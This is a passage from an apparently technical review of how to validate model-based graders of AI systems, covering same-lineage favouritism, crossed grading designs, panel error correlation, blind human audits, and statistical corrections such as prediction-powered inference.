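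The experts' verdict on Claude's scores suggests that Claude was too strict, but it doesn't show that Gemini was a good grader. He et al. deliberately chose high-quality units, so a grader that always gave full marks would also have done well. Gemini's average of 2.96 means that it gave full marks at least 95% of the time.

Some studies validate a grader by comparing it with one from another developer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' sentence completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same completions, and the two graders reached a κ of 0.65. The comparison included no human grades, so errors that both graders made would have raised their agreement. An overly strict grader would do little harm here,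 however, because the main result is the difference between its scores for two versions of one model, one trained on insecure code and the other on secure code.

A rival's model used as the grader still shares some mistakes with the evaluated system, which weakens it as an independent check. Kim and colleagues found that even unrelated models often choose the same wrong answer.

### Scoring every system with every grader

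In a crossed design, every grader scores every system, including those from its own developer. If grader A and system A come from one developer, and grader B and system B from another, both graders score both systems. The evaluator keeps each grader's scores for its own developer's systems as a measurement, even if they don't count towards the final ranking.

| | System A | System B | System A's lead |
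|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Grader A's scores | 3.4 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Grader B's scores | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

If each developer's grader scored only the rival's system, system A would get 3.5 and system B would get 3.2, so the worse system would win by 0.3 points. The full table avoids this. A grader's strictness affects both of its scores equally and drops out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Without favouritism, both graders should therefore report the same lead. Here the two leads differ by 0.4 points:

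F = (S_AA − S_AB) − (S_BA − S_BB)

S_AB is grader A's score for system B, and the other terms follow the same pattern. F is the total favouritism of both graders, so it can't show how much comes from each. A third grader unrelated to either system can help. If that grader also puts system B ahead by 0.2 points, grader A's scores are probably the biased ones.

The design fails if all the graders overrate the same system. F is then zero, and the shared error looks like higher quality.

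Graders can differ in strictness without favouring related models, as in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025). That paper used DeepSeek v3.2 to grade systems that included an older DeepSeek model, R1. DeepSeek v3.2 scored R1's answers 0.128 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did. But it also scored other developers' models 0.114 to 0.122 points higher, so the additional difference for R1 was at most 0.014 points.

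*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used a larger crossed design to compare two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. One started from Granite-4.1-8B and the other from Qwen3-8B. Five graders (a larger Granite, a larger Qwen, a Gemma, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) scored every answer on seven criteria. The Granite coach's average for correctness ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 across graders, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under any single grader, the two coaches differed by at most 0.036, so the choice of grader changed the score about six times as much as the choice of coach.

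Gemma was related to neither coach, so the researchers tested for favouritism by checking whether the Granite and Qwen graders favoured their related coaches more than Gemma did. None of the 14 comparisons showed significant favouritism, and the only significant difference was that the Qwen grader judged its related coach's correctness more harshly than Gemma did. But the test could have missed a bias large enough to matter. On safety, the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen grader's favouritism extended to 0.045, while no grader scored the two coaches more than 0.024 apart.

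The crossed design also can't detect a bias that helps every system in the comparison. A Claude model had written the training data for both coaches, so a preference for Claude's style would have raised both scores and looked like leniency. DeShong and colleagues therefore checked whether Claude's scores rose relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the amount of Claude-written training data increased. For correctness, they rose with the Qwen coach (+0.109) but fell with the Granite coach (−0.053). No criterion showed a rise for both coaches. The researchers regard all these checks as a way to choose candidates for expert review, since no dental expert had graded the answers.

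With many graders and criteria, a statistical model can estimate strictness directly. Exam researchers have long used the many-facet Rasch model for this, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and model graders of summaries. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = q − s − d − t_c

P(c) is the probability that a grader gives score *c*. On the right, *q* is the summary's quality, *s* is the grader's strictness, *d* is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and t_c is the difficulty of moving from score *c* to the next. If one grader's *s* is higher than another's by 1, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 37% as large.

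This model gives each grader a single strictness for all answers. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently. A grader that is lenient only towards a related system is one such case, so the evaluator has to add a term for each grader-system pair.

*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression for the same purpose. The slope measures how closely a grader follows a set of reference scores, and an added constant measures the bonus the grader gives its own answers. In a crossed design, the other graders must provide the reference scores, so the reliability of the result depends on theirs.

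### Panels and the effective number of graders

A panel combines the verdicts of several graders, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. In 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed panels of smaller models from different families. According to Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the 2024 paper's main result was that panels outperformed single large graders on six datasets.

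The benefit of a panel depends on its graders making mistakes on different answers. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same mistakes.

Most real panels lie between these extremes. If every pair of graders has an error correlation of ρ, the average of *n* graders is as precise as the average of

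n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three graders whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4. Adding more graders with the same correlation can never raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language questions and on RewardBench. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. Each language question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

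| Test | Average error correlation | Effective number of graders | Panel accuracy | Best single grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and more elaborate ways of combining their votes hardly helped.

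Some of this correlation comes from the questions rather than the models. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each question, and by the same formula these counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The draws were independent for each question, so the shortfall reflects questions on which people disagree. But the models still counted as only 2.7 independent votes on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

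Larger panels have not done much better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three sets of language questions and found an effective number of 2.0 to 2.2. They also found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different errors increased a related measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

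A panel can still outperform all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. The combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent graders, but together they outperformed each one alone. Kohli's comparison is also somewhat unfair to panels, because an evaluator needs correct answers to identify the best single grader.

Evidence is mixed on whether to choose graders from different families. *SynthAVE* found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's MNLI test, the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Restricting the panel to the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9,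 because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

An evaluator can't measure error correlation without knowing which verdicts were errors. Correlation between scores can be high even without shared errors, because two perfect graders would give identical scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 graders and concludes that panels on its datasets can't exceed about 1.4 to 2.0 effective graders. These correlations seem to be between scores. If so, they partly reflect real differences in quality between the answers, and the limit is too low.

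A panel can still reduce the harm from one related grader. Suppose a grader catches 50% of a related system's bad answers and 80% of an unrelated system's, while two other graders each catch 80% of both. If the graders' errors are independent, a majority vote catches 80% of the related system's bad answers and 89.6% of the unrelated system's, so the gap falls from 30 points to 9.6. But if one of the other graders misses exactly the same half of the related system's bad answers as the first, the majority vote catches only 50% of them, no better than the first grader alone.

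### Answers that are right or wrong by construction

Testing a grader on answers whose correct grades are certain avoids the problem of graders validating each other. The evaluator hides those grades from the grader and measures the grader's sensitivity and specificity. This method assumes that the mistakes in the test answers resemble those in the answers it will later grade.

Verifiable problems are the easiest source. JudgeBench consists of such problems, and Chen and colleagues used maths and programming tasks in the same way.

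The answer key must not come from a related model. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because some of its labels came from models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions. *Enginuity* has a milder version of this problem in a separate task where models list the parts in a diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed the answer key from the manuals, and Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the models tested. People checked 50 of the transcribed tables and found 819 of 830 items correct, so transcription errors probably had little effect.

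For tasks without a single right answer, evaluators can plant errors in a good answer, such as a changed dose or a missing required step, and check whether the grader detects them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 constructed short answers, each with a checklist of ten elements that are present or absent by design. It counts how often a grader marks an absent element as present (a false accept) and how often it marks a present element as absent (a false reject). The counts have to be separate because the two errors can cancel out in a total score. If an answer contains seven of the ten elements and the grader makes one error of each kind, it still awards seven points.

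Sometimes a system produces obviously bad answers by accident. In the dental study, 35 of the Qwen coach's answers ran into the length limit, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four graders scored these answers 0.37 to 0.55 points lower for relevance than the coach's other answers. The Granite grader gave them 0.979, compared with 0.992 for the others, so it effectively failed to detect the problem.

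GPT-6.1 Sol rated the same 35 answers slightly higher for completeness, which DeShong and colleagues count as a failure. But most of the bad text came after the coaching, so the answers could still have covered everything required. A known defect establishes the correct grade only for the criteria it affects.

An evaluator can test a grader for bias, rather than accuracy, using pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in one property, such as length, formatting or author label, and checking whether the grade changes. Panickssery and colleagues did this by putting the wrong writer's name on summaries. Labels are easy to change without affecting anything else, but length is harder because padding can make an answer worse.

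These tests can't reveal a blind spot shared by models of the same lineage unless they include the errors those models make. A grader might catch every altered dose and missing step, yet accept a false claim that it and a related model both learned from the same data. Having a model from the grader's family plant the errors is unlikely to help. A model generally needs the correct answer to plant an error, so the test would leave out errors that come from missing knowledge.

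A better source is the related system's own mistakes on problems that code can check.

1. Give the same problems to the related system and to an unrelated one.
2. Use code to find each system's wrong answers.
3. Have the grader assess those answers without seeing the answer key.
4. Compare its specificity for the two systems, first on all their wrong answers and then only on problems that both systems got wrong.

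The first comparison shows the total disadvantage to the unrelated system. The second largely removes differences in difficulty, so any remaining gap is more likely to come from shared errors or favouritism. About 40 wrong answers from each system give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 80% to 50%, but a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 from each for the same chance of detection.

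This test needs no new human grades, but its result may not carry over to open-ended work. Preference leakage, for example, was weaker on maths than on writing, so a grader could grade both systems fairly on maths problems and still favour essays from the system related to it.

### Records that no grader produced

Some judgements concern events that software records automatically. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A model read each session's transcript and classified the kind of work. Claude Code's usage log recorded whether the session had added or deleted any lines of code. The log showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had classified as creating or modifying code.

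This is good evidence that the classifier wasn't applying coding labels to sessions without coding work, and it doesn't depend on another model. But the figure only covers sessions that received a coding label, so it doesn't show how many code changes the classifier missed. It would also be weaker evidence if most sessions without a coding label changed code too. An evaluator needs telemetry from sessions with and without the label to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

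Records can check some judgements about a coding session, but each leaves something open.

| Judgement | Possible record | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The session changed code | Lines added or deleted | Whether the change was an improvement |
| The code works | Test results | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| The session completed the task | A matching commit (a saved change to the code) | Whether anyone used the result |
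| The work was valuable | Prices of similar freelance jobs | Its value to this particular user |

Other judgements leave no direct record. Anthropic also had models rate the user's expertise and decide whether the user or Claude had made each important decision. Telemetry can show whether such ratings rise and fall with related activity, but it can't show whether a particular rating is right. Ratings of whether an explanation was clear or advice was kind have the same limit. Forecasts are easier to check because the event eventually happens or doesn't, as in Prophet Arena.

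Anthropic used evidence of this kind to define a stricter measure of success. A session counted as a verified success only if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions with novice users were at least partly successful 77% of the time, but only 15% were verified successes. The gap is partly because the first figure includes partial successes, and some of it may come from successful work that left no hard signal.

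Such signals can also be biased. People in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, slightly above software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. A comparison of two agents could be biased in the same way if one commits its work more often or asks users for confirmation. Anthropic still has a strong reason to use records where they exist, since it warns that these sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

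## Checks with new human grades and statistical correction

An evaluator can check how a grader scores a new system's open-ended answers by having people grade a sample of them. A small sample is enough to reveal a large error in the grader. Determining which of two similar systems is better takes far more human grades, and statistical methods that combine human grades with the grader's scores reduce the number needed only modestly.

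### A blind audit of the new system

In a blind audit, people grade fresh answers without knowing which system wrote them or what the grader decided.

1. Give every system in the comparison the same questions, and draw a random sample of each system's answers.
2. Remove the systems' names and any text that reveals them, then shuffle the answers together.
3. Have people grade the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.
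4. Run the grader on the same answers, using the version and prompt that produced the scores under test.
5. Calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each system separately.

Hiding the model's verdicts from the human graders matters because people may adopt them, as some MT-Bench voters did. Hiding which system wrote an answer is harder, since the system's style can reveal it.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example audits 200 answers from each of the two new systems. On average, the counts would be as follows.

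| | Same-lineage system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Humans passed | 140 | 148 |
| The grader also passed | 133 | 141 |
| Humans failed | 60 | 52 |
| The grader also failed | 30 | 42 |
| Specificity, with 95% confidence interval | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.62) | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.89) |

The specificity of 0.80 from the old answers doesn't apply to the same-lineage system, because it is far outside the audit's interval for that system.

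Smaller changes require many more human grades to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70, the evaluator needs about 280 bad answers from the new system, partly because the 0.80 estimate comes from only 300 bad answers. If 30% of the new system's answers are bad, people would have to grade more than 900 answers to find that many.

The audit also doesn't show which system is better. Human graders passed 70% of the same-lineage system's sample and 74% of the rival's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favor of the same-lineage system to 13 in favor of the rival. An evaluator would need about 1,970 human grades per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points. Comparing the systems question by question would take fewer grades if they tended to fail the same questions.

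### Correcting a score with old error rates

If the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra turns a reported pass rate into an estimate of the human one:

corrected pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model-based graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the reported score and the error rates. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

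The old error rates give the right correction for the rival. The corrected pass rate is (0.755 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.74, which equals the human pass rate. If the grader scores 2,000 of the rival's answers, the standard error is about 0.017, compared with 0.031 for 200 new human grades, so the evaluator gets a more precise estimate without paying human graders.

For the same-lineage system, the same calculation gives (0.815 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.82, although humans pass only 70% of its answers. The 95% interval, 0.79 to 0.85, is narrow but excludes the human pass rate. The calculation assumed a specificity of 0.80, which still needed testing. The correction also increases the system's false lead over the rival from six points to eight. When an evaluator uses the same error rates for two systems, the formula divides the gap between their scores by J, which cannot change their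 order if J is positive.

Lee and colleagues allow the share of good answers to differ between the old and new data, but assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Their reason is that evaluators commonly use the same grader and prompt throughout. This reason is weak when the systems being graded differ, because a new system's mistakes may be harder to spot even with the same prompt.

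*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this condition on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
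| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 |

In biology, Gemma 4 was much worse at grading its relative, Gemma 3, than at grading Qwen. Mistral Large, which comes from another company, had nearly the same gap. This was apparently because Gemma 3's biology answers were harder for both to grade, rather than because of shared lineage. An evaluator therefore can't rely on lineage alone to decide whether to reuse error rates. In this more difficult subject, a comparison that reused them favoured the wrong system with confidence.

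Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between systems and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that reuse is safe, since a small sample can easily miss a difference. The check also requires human grades for each system, so reuse saves less human grading.

Putting the audit's fresh error rates into the formula gives the correct pass rate, but less precisely than averaging the human grades. With a specificity of 0.50, the formula gives (0.815 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.70. With 200 human grades and 2,000 graded answers, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.055, compared with 0.032 for the average of the 200 human grades. The formula uses the human grades to estimate error rates but does not use the most useful fact about them, which is how many answers people passed. Dividing by a J of 0.45 then magnifies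 the noise.

Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than the same number of human grades used directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

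An evaluator without new human grades can at least report a range for the corrected pass rate. If the grader's specificity on the same-lineage system could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80, that system's corrected pass rate is between 0.70 and 0.82. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes a more formal approach and builds the grader's error rates into the estimation.

### Prediction-powered inference

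A better way to use the audit is to measure the grader's average error on the new system and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For a pass rate, the estimate is

(average of the grader's grades on *N* further answers) + (average of human grade minus grader's grade on *n* audited answers)

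For the same-lineage system, the grader passes 81.5% of the further answers. On the audited answers, the human pass rate is 11.5 points below the grader's, so the estimate is 0.815 − 0.115 = 0.70.

The estimate is unbiased because the grader's average grade appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If both sets of answers are random samples from the same system, these two terms cancel on average and leave the human pass rate. This holds whether the grader's errors come from missing knowledge, a preference for its own style or a shared base model.

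The statistical correction requires human grades for the system under test. With past human grades instead, the correction is only 2.5 points, and the error returns.

| Estimate | Same-lineage system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Grader's reported rate | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Error-rate correction with old grades | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with old grades | 0.79 | 0.73 |
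| Prediction-powered estimate with fresh grades | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Error-rate correction has one advantage, seen in the rival's row of results with old grades. It accounts for the rise in the share of good answers from 70% to 74%, whereas the prediction-powered estimate with old grades reuses a bias estimate that was right only for the old mix of good and bad answers.

Fresh grades fix the bias but add surprisingly little precision. The standard error is

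√(variance of the grader's grades / *N* + variance of the differences / *n*)

With 2,000 further answers and 200 audited ones, the standard error is √(0.151/2,000 + 0.172/200), or about 0.031. The 200 human grades alone give 0.032. The model's grades differ from human grades so often on this system that estimating the grader's error is almost as hard as estimating the pass rate directly.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight to give the grader, where 0 ignores the grader and 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.57, which lowers the standard error to 0.028, as if people had graded about 270 answers instead of 200. For the rival, where the grader is more accurate, the standard error falls from 0.031 to 0.021, equivalent to about 430 human grades. *PPI++* finds that tuning the weight is essentially never worse than using human grades alone.

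*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the method works, and each condition has a counterpart in grading.

The audited answers must represent all the answers. If people skip the longest ones, the audit can't measure how the grader scores them. Weighting can correct an unrepresentative sample when the chance of being graded depends only on something the evaluator knows, such as length, but not when it depends on the missing grade itself, for example if people give up on an answer because it is bad. In that case, even an average of the human grades alone is biased.

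The evaluator also must not tune the grader on the audited answers. Suppose someone rewrites the rubric until the grader matches nearly all 200 human grades, but it still passes 78% of the other answers. The measured error is then close to zero, so the estimate stays near 0.78. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their house-price example it made the confidence intervals too narrow.

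Finally, the method estimates what people would have said. Errors that the human graders miss stay in the result, however many answers they grade.

### Why correction can at best halve the human grades

Even a better formula can get only limited help from the grader. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human grades needed for a given precision by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the grader.

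The proof assumes that grades are pass/fail and that people grade a random sample of answers. It covers methods that treat the grader as a black box and don't model which questions are hard. "No more accurate" means that the grader agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of answers the system gets right.

The number of human grades that statistical correction saves depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's grades and the human ones. At best, correction multiplies the effective number of human grades by 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that under their assumptions ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed two.

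A system that gets 90 of 100 answers right shows why. If the grader agrees with people on 90% of the answers, it makes ten mistakes, as many as the system does. In the best case, it fails all ten bad answers and also fails ten good ones by mistake. Half of the 20 answers it fails are then good, so people still have to check all 20 to tell which are which. Other combinations of ten mistakes are worse, although agreement is still 90%.

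| The grader's ten mistakes | What 100 human grades are worth |
|---|---|
| It fails ten good answers | 180 |
| It fails five good answers and passes five bad ones | 125 |
| It passes all ten bad answers | 100 |

In the last case, the grader passes everything and is no help at all. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a saving in human grades.

The maximum multiplier rises as the grader becomes more accurate than the system. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum rises from two to four. In the running example, the grader agrees with people on 81.5% of the same-lineage system's answers, which is higher than the system's 70% pass rate, so the limit of two doesn't strictly apply. But because of the kind of errors the grader makes, the best possible multiplier is still only about 1.4 for this system, compared with about 2.4 for the rival.

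In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that multipliers on MMLU were usually well below two, except when the strongest models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, multipliers were below two for every system. Using the grader's probability for an answer instead of a yes/no verdict helped a little.

Graders avoid the theorem's limit on tasks where checking is easier than answering. A grader can be far more accurate than the system it grades if it has a correct reference answer, or if it only has to check whether a report contains a particular figure. Newer graders don't avoid the limit just by being newer, because the systems they grade have improved too. The limit is most relevant to the uses that evaluators find hardest, such as judging expert work from a new system that may be better than the grader.

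The reduction in human grading can still be worthwhile. Detecting the four-point difference between the two systems takes about 1,970 human grades per system, or about 1,130 with the best weighting and unlimited grader verdicts.

### Graders that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a new system's quality without any human grades for it. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had each model grade the feedback from all 14. Experts also graded every piece of feedback from six of the systems, and judged between 86.5% and 95.4% of it valid, depending on the system.

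The graders recognized good feedback but also accepted most of the bad feedback. Sensitivity was generally above 96% and specificity below 25%. The researchers call this pattern agreeableness bias. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, overall accuracy still looked high. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, at 53.5%, but also the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%.

Combining the graders helped less than one might expect, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 of them and no voting rule could have caught it. The best rule rejected a piece of feedback if at least four graders did. After the team repaired badly formatted verdicts, this rule estimated each system's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points.

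That success depended on two kinds of error nearly cancelling out. The rule had a specificity of 30.9%, so it accepted over two-thirds of the invalid feedback, but it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the estimate is only about one point too high. If the rule had the same error rates on a system whose feedback was 70% valid, the estimate would be almost 18 points too high.

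The researchers' other method was a regression that explicitly estimates the graders' error rates. It assumes that each grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all systems. These two values and a system's true rate determine the rate that the grader reports.

Fourteen graders scoring 14 systems produce 196 reported rates. The 42 unknowns are a true rate for each system and two error rates for each grader. A computer searches for the values that best fit the reported rates while staying close to the known results for the human-graded systems. Without any human-graded systems, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the fit reproduced the graders' leniency. With five human-graded systems, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

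The 1.2 and the 2.8 are not quite comparable. The 2.8 is the largest error across all six systems, and the researchers chose the four-vote threshold using those same systems. The 1.2 is an average over repeated tests, each leaving out a different system. Even so, with four or more human-graded systems, the regression's worst result was better than the best voting rule's.

The systems were also so similar that their results could be predicted fairly well without a grader. Predicting each system's result from the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halved that error, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the comparison with 15.8 suggests.

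It is doubtful whether the result would hold for a system unlike the other five. Jain and colleagues call stable error rates "a strong assumption" and note that a grader's ability to detect bad feedback may depend on the system that produced it. When specificity is low, even a small change in it can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 has a J of only 0.21. If its specificity on a new system is really 0.15, correcting with the old value overestimates the share of valid feedback by about 3 points when the true share is 93%, and by about 14 points when it is 70%.

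Using 14 graders would limit the error if only a few of them were related to the new system, because the others would partly offset their effect on the estimate. It wouldn't help if the new system's errors were harder for all of them to spot. The regression is therefore promising for a series of similar systems doing the same task, but the experiment gives little reason to trust it for a system with a very different error rate or new kinds of mistake. The data and code are public, according to the team's own summary, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, so others could test the regression on such a system.

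### Choosing which answers to grade

An audit mainly requires human time, and the amount varies enormously between tasks. The Singapore team needed about 200 person-hours to grade roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback from five systems, or two to three minutes each. Grading 200 items at that speed would take about eight hours, while 200 comparisons would take more than 360 hours at the 109 minutes that *GDPval*'s experts needed for a first grading.

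An evaluator with a fixed budget for human grades should first decide how to divide the grades among systems. If 400 grades are spread evenly over ten systems with a 30% failure rate, each system has only about 12 bad answers, too few to estimate specificity precisely. Evaluators can usually do better by concentrating the grades on systems that are close together in the ranking and on those related to the grader, since errors there are most likely to change the result.

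Within a system, people can grade a larger share of the answers on which two graders disagree. Suppose the evaluator runs a second, unrelated grader on 2,000 answers from the same-lineage system. This grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. The most efficient split of 200 human grades is then roughly as follows.

| Verdicts | Answers | Share that humans would pass | Human grades | Answers that each human grade represents |
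|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 1,324 | 95% | 109 | 12.1 |
| Graders disagree | 433 | 31% | 79 | 5.5 |
| Both graders fail | 243 | 1% | 12 | 20.3 |

The evaluator has to weight each human grade by the number of answers it represents. Without the weights, the pass rate would be about 64%, because the sample contains too many disputed answers. With them, it is 70%, with a standard error of about 0.020. Sampling the three groups in proportion to their size would give a standard error of 0.021, so most of the improvement over 0.032 comes from the second grader rather than from oversampling disputed answers.

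People still need to grade some answers on which the two graders agree. In this example, both graders pass about 60 bad answers, and auditing only the disagreements would miss all of them. If the graders shared more mistakes, there would be more such answers and the gain in precision would be smaller.

The evaluator should fix the sampling plan before seeing any human grades. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume a plan fixed in advance. Choosing new comparisons based on earlier results requires a method designed for adaptive sampling, and the paper develops one for ranking LLMs.

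An audit also has to be repeated, but not always in full. When only the grader or its prompt changes, the evaluator can run the new version on answers people have already graded, provided nobody used those grades to tune it. When the evaluated system changes, its new answers need new human grades, which can become difficult to get over time. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts judged models' work on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the organization loses access to the original experts. A new group may grade differently, so *EuroExec* says the numbers would need statistical cross-checking. The new group could provide the data for that check by re-grading some of the old answers.
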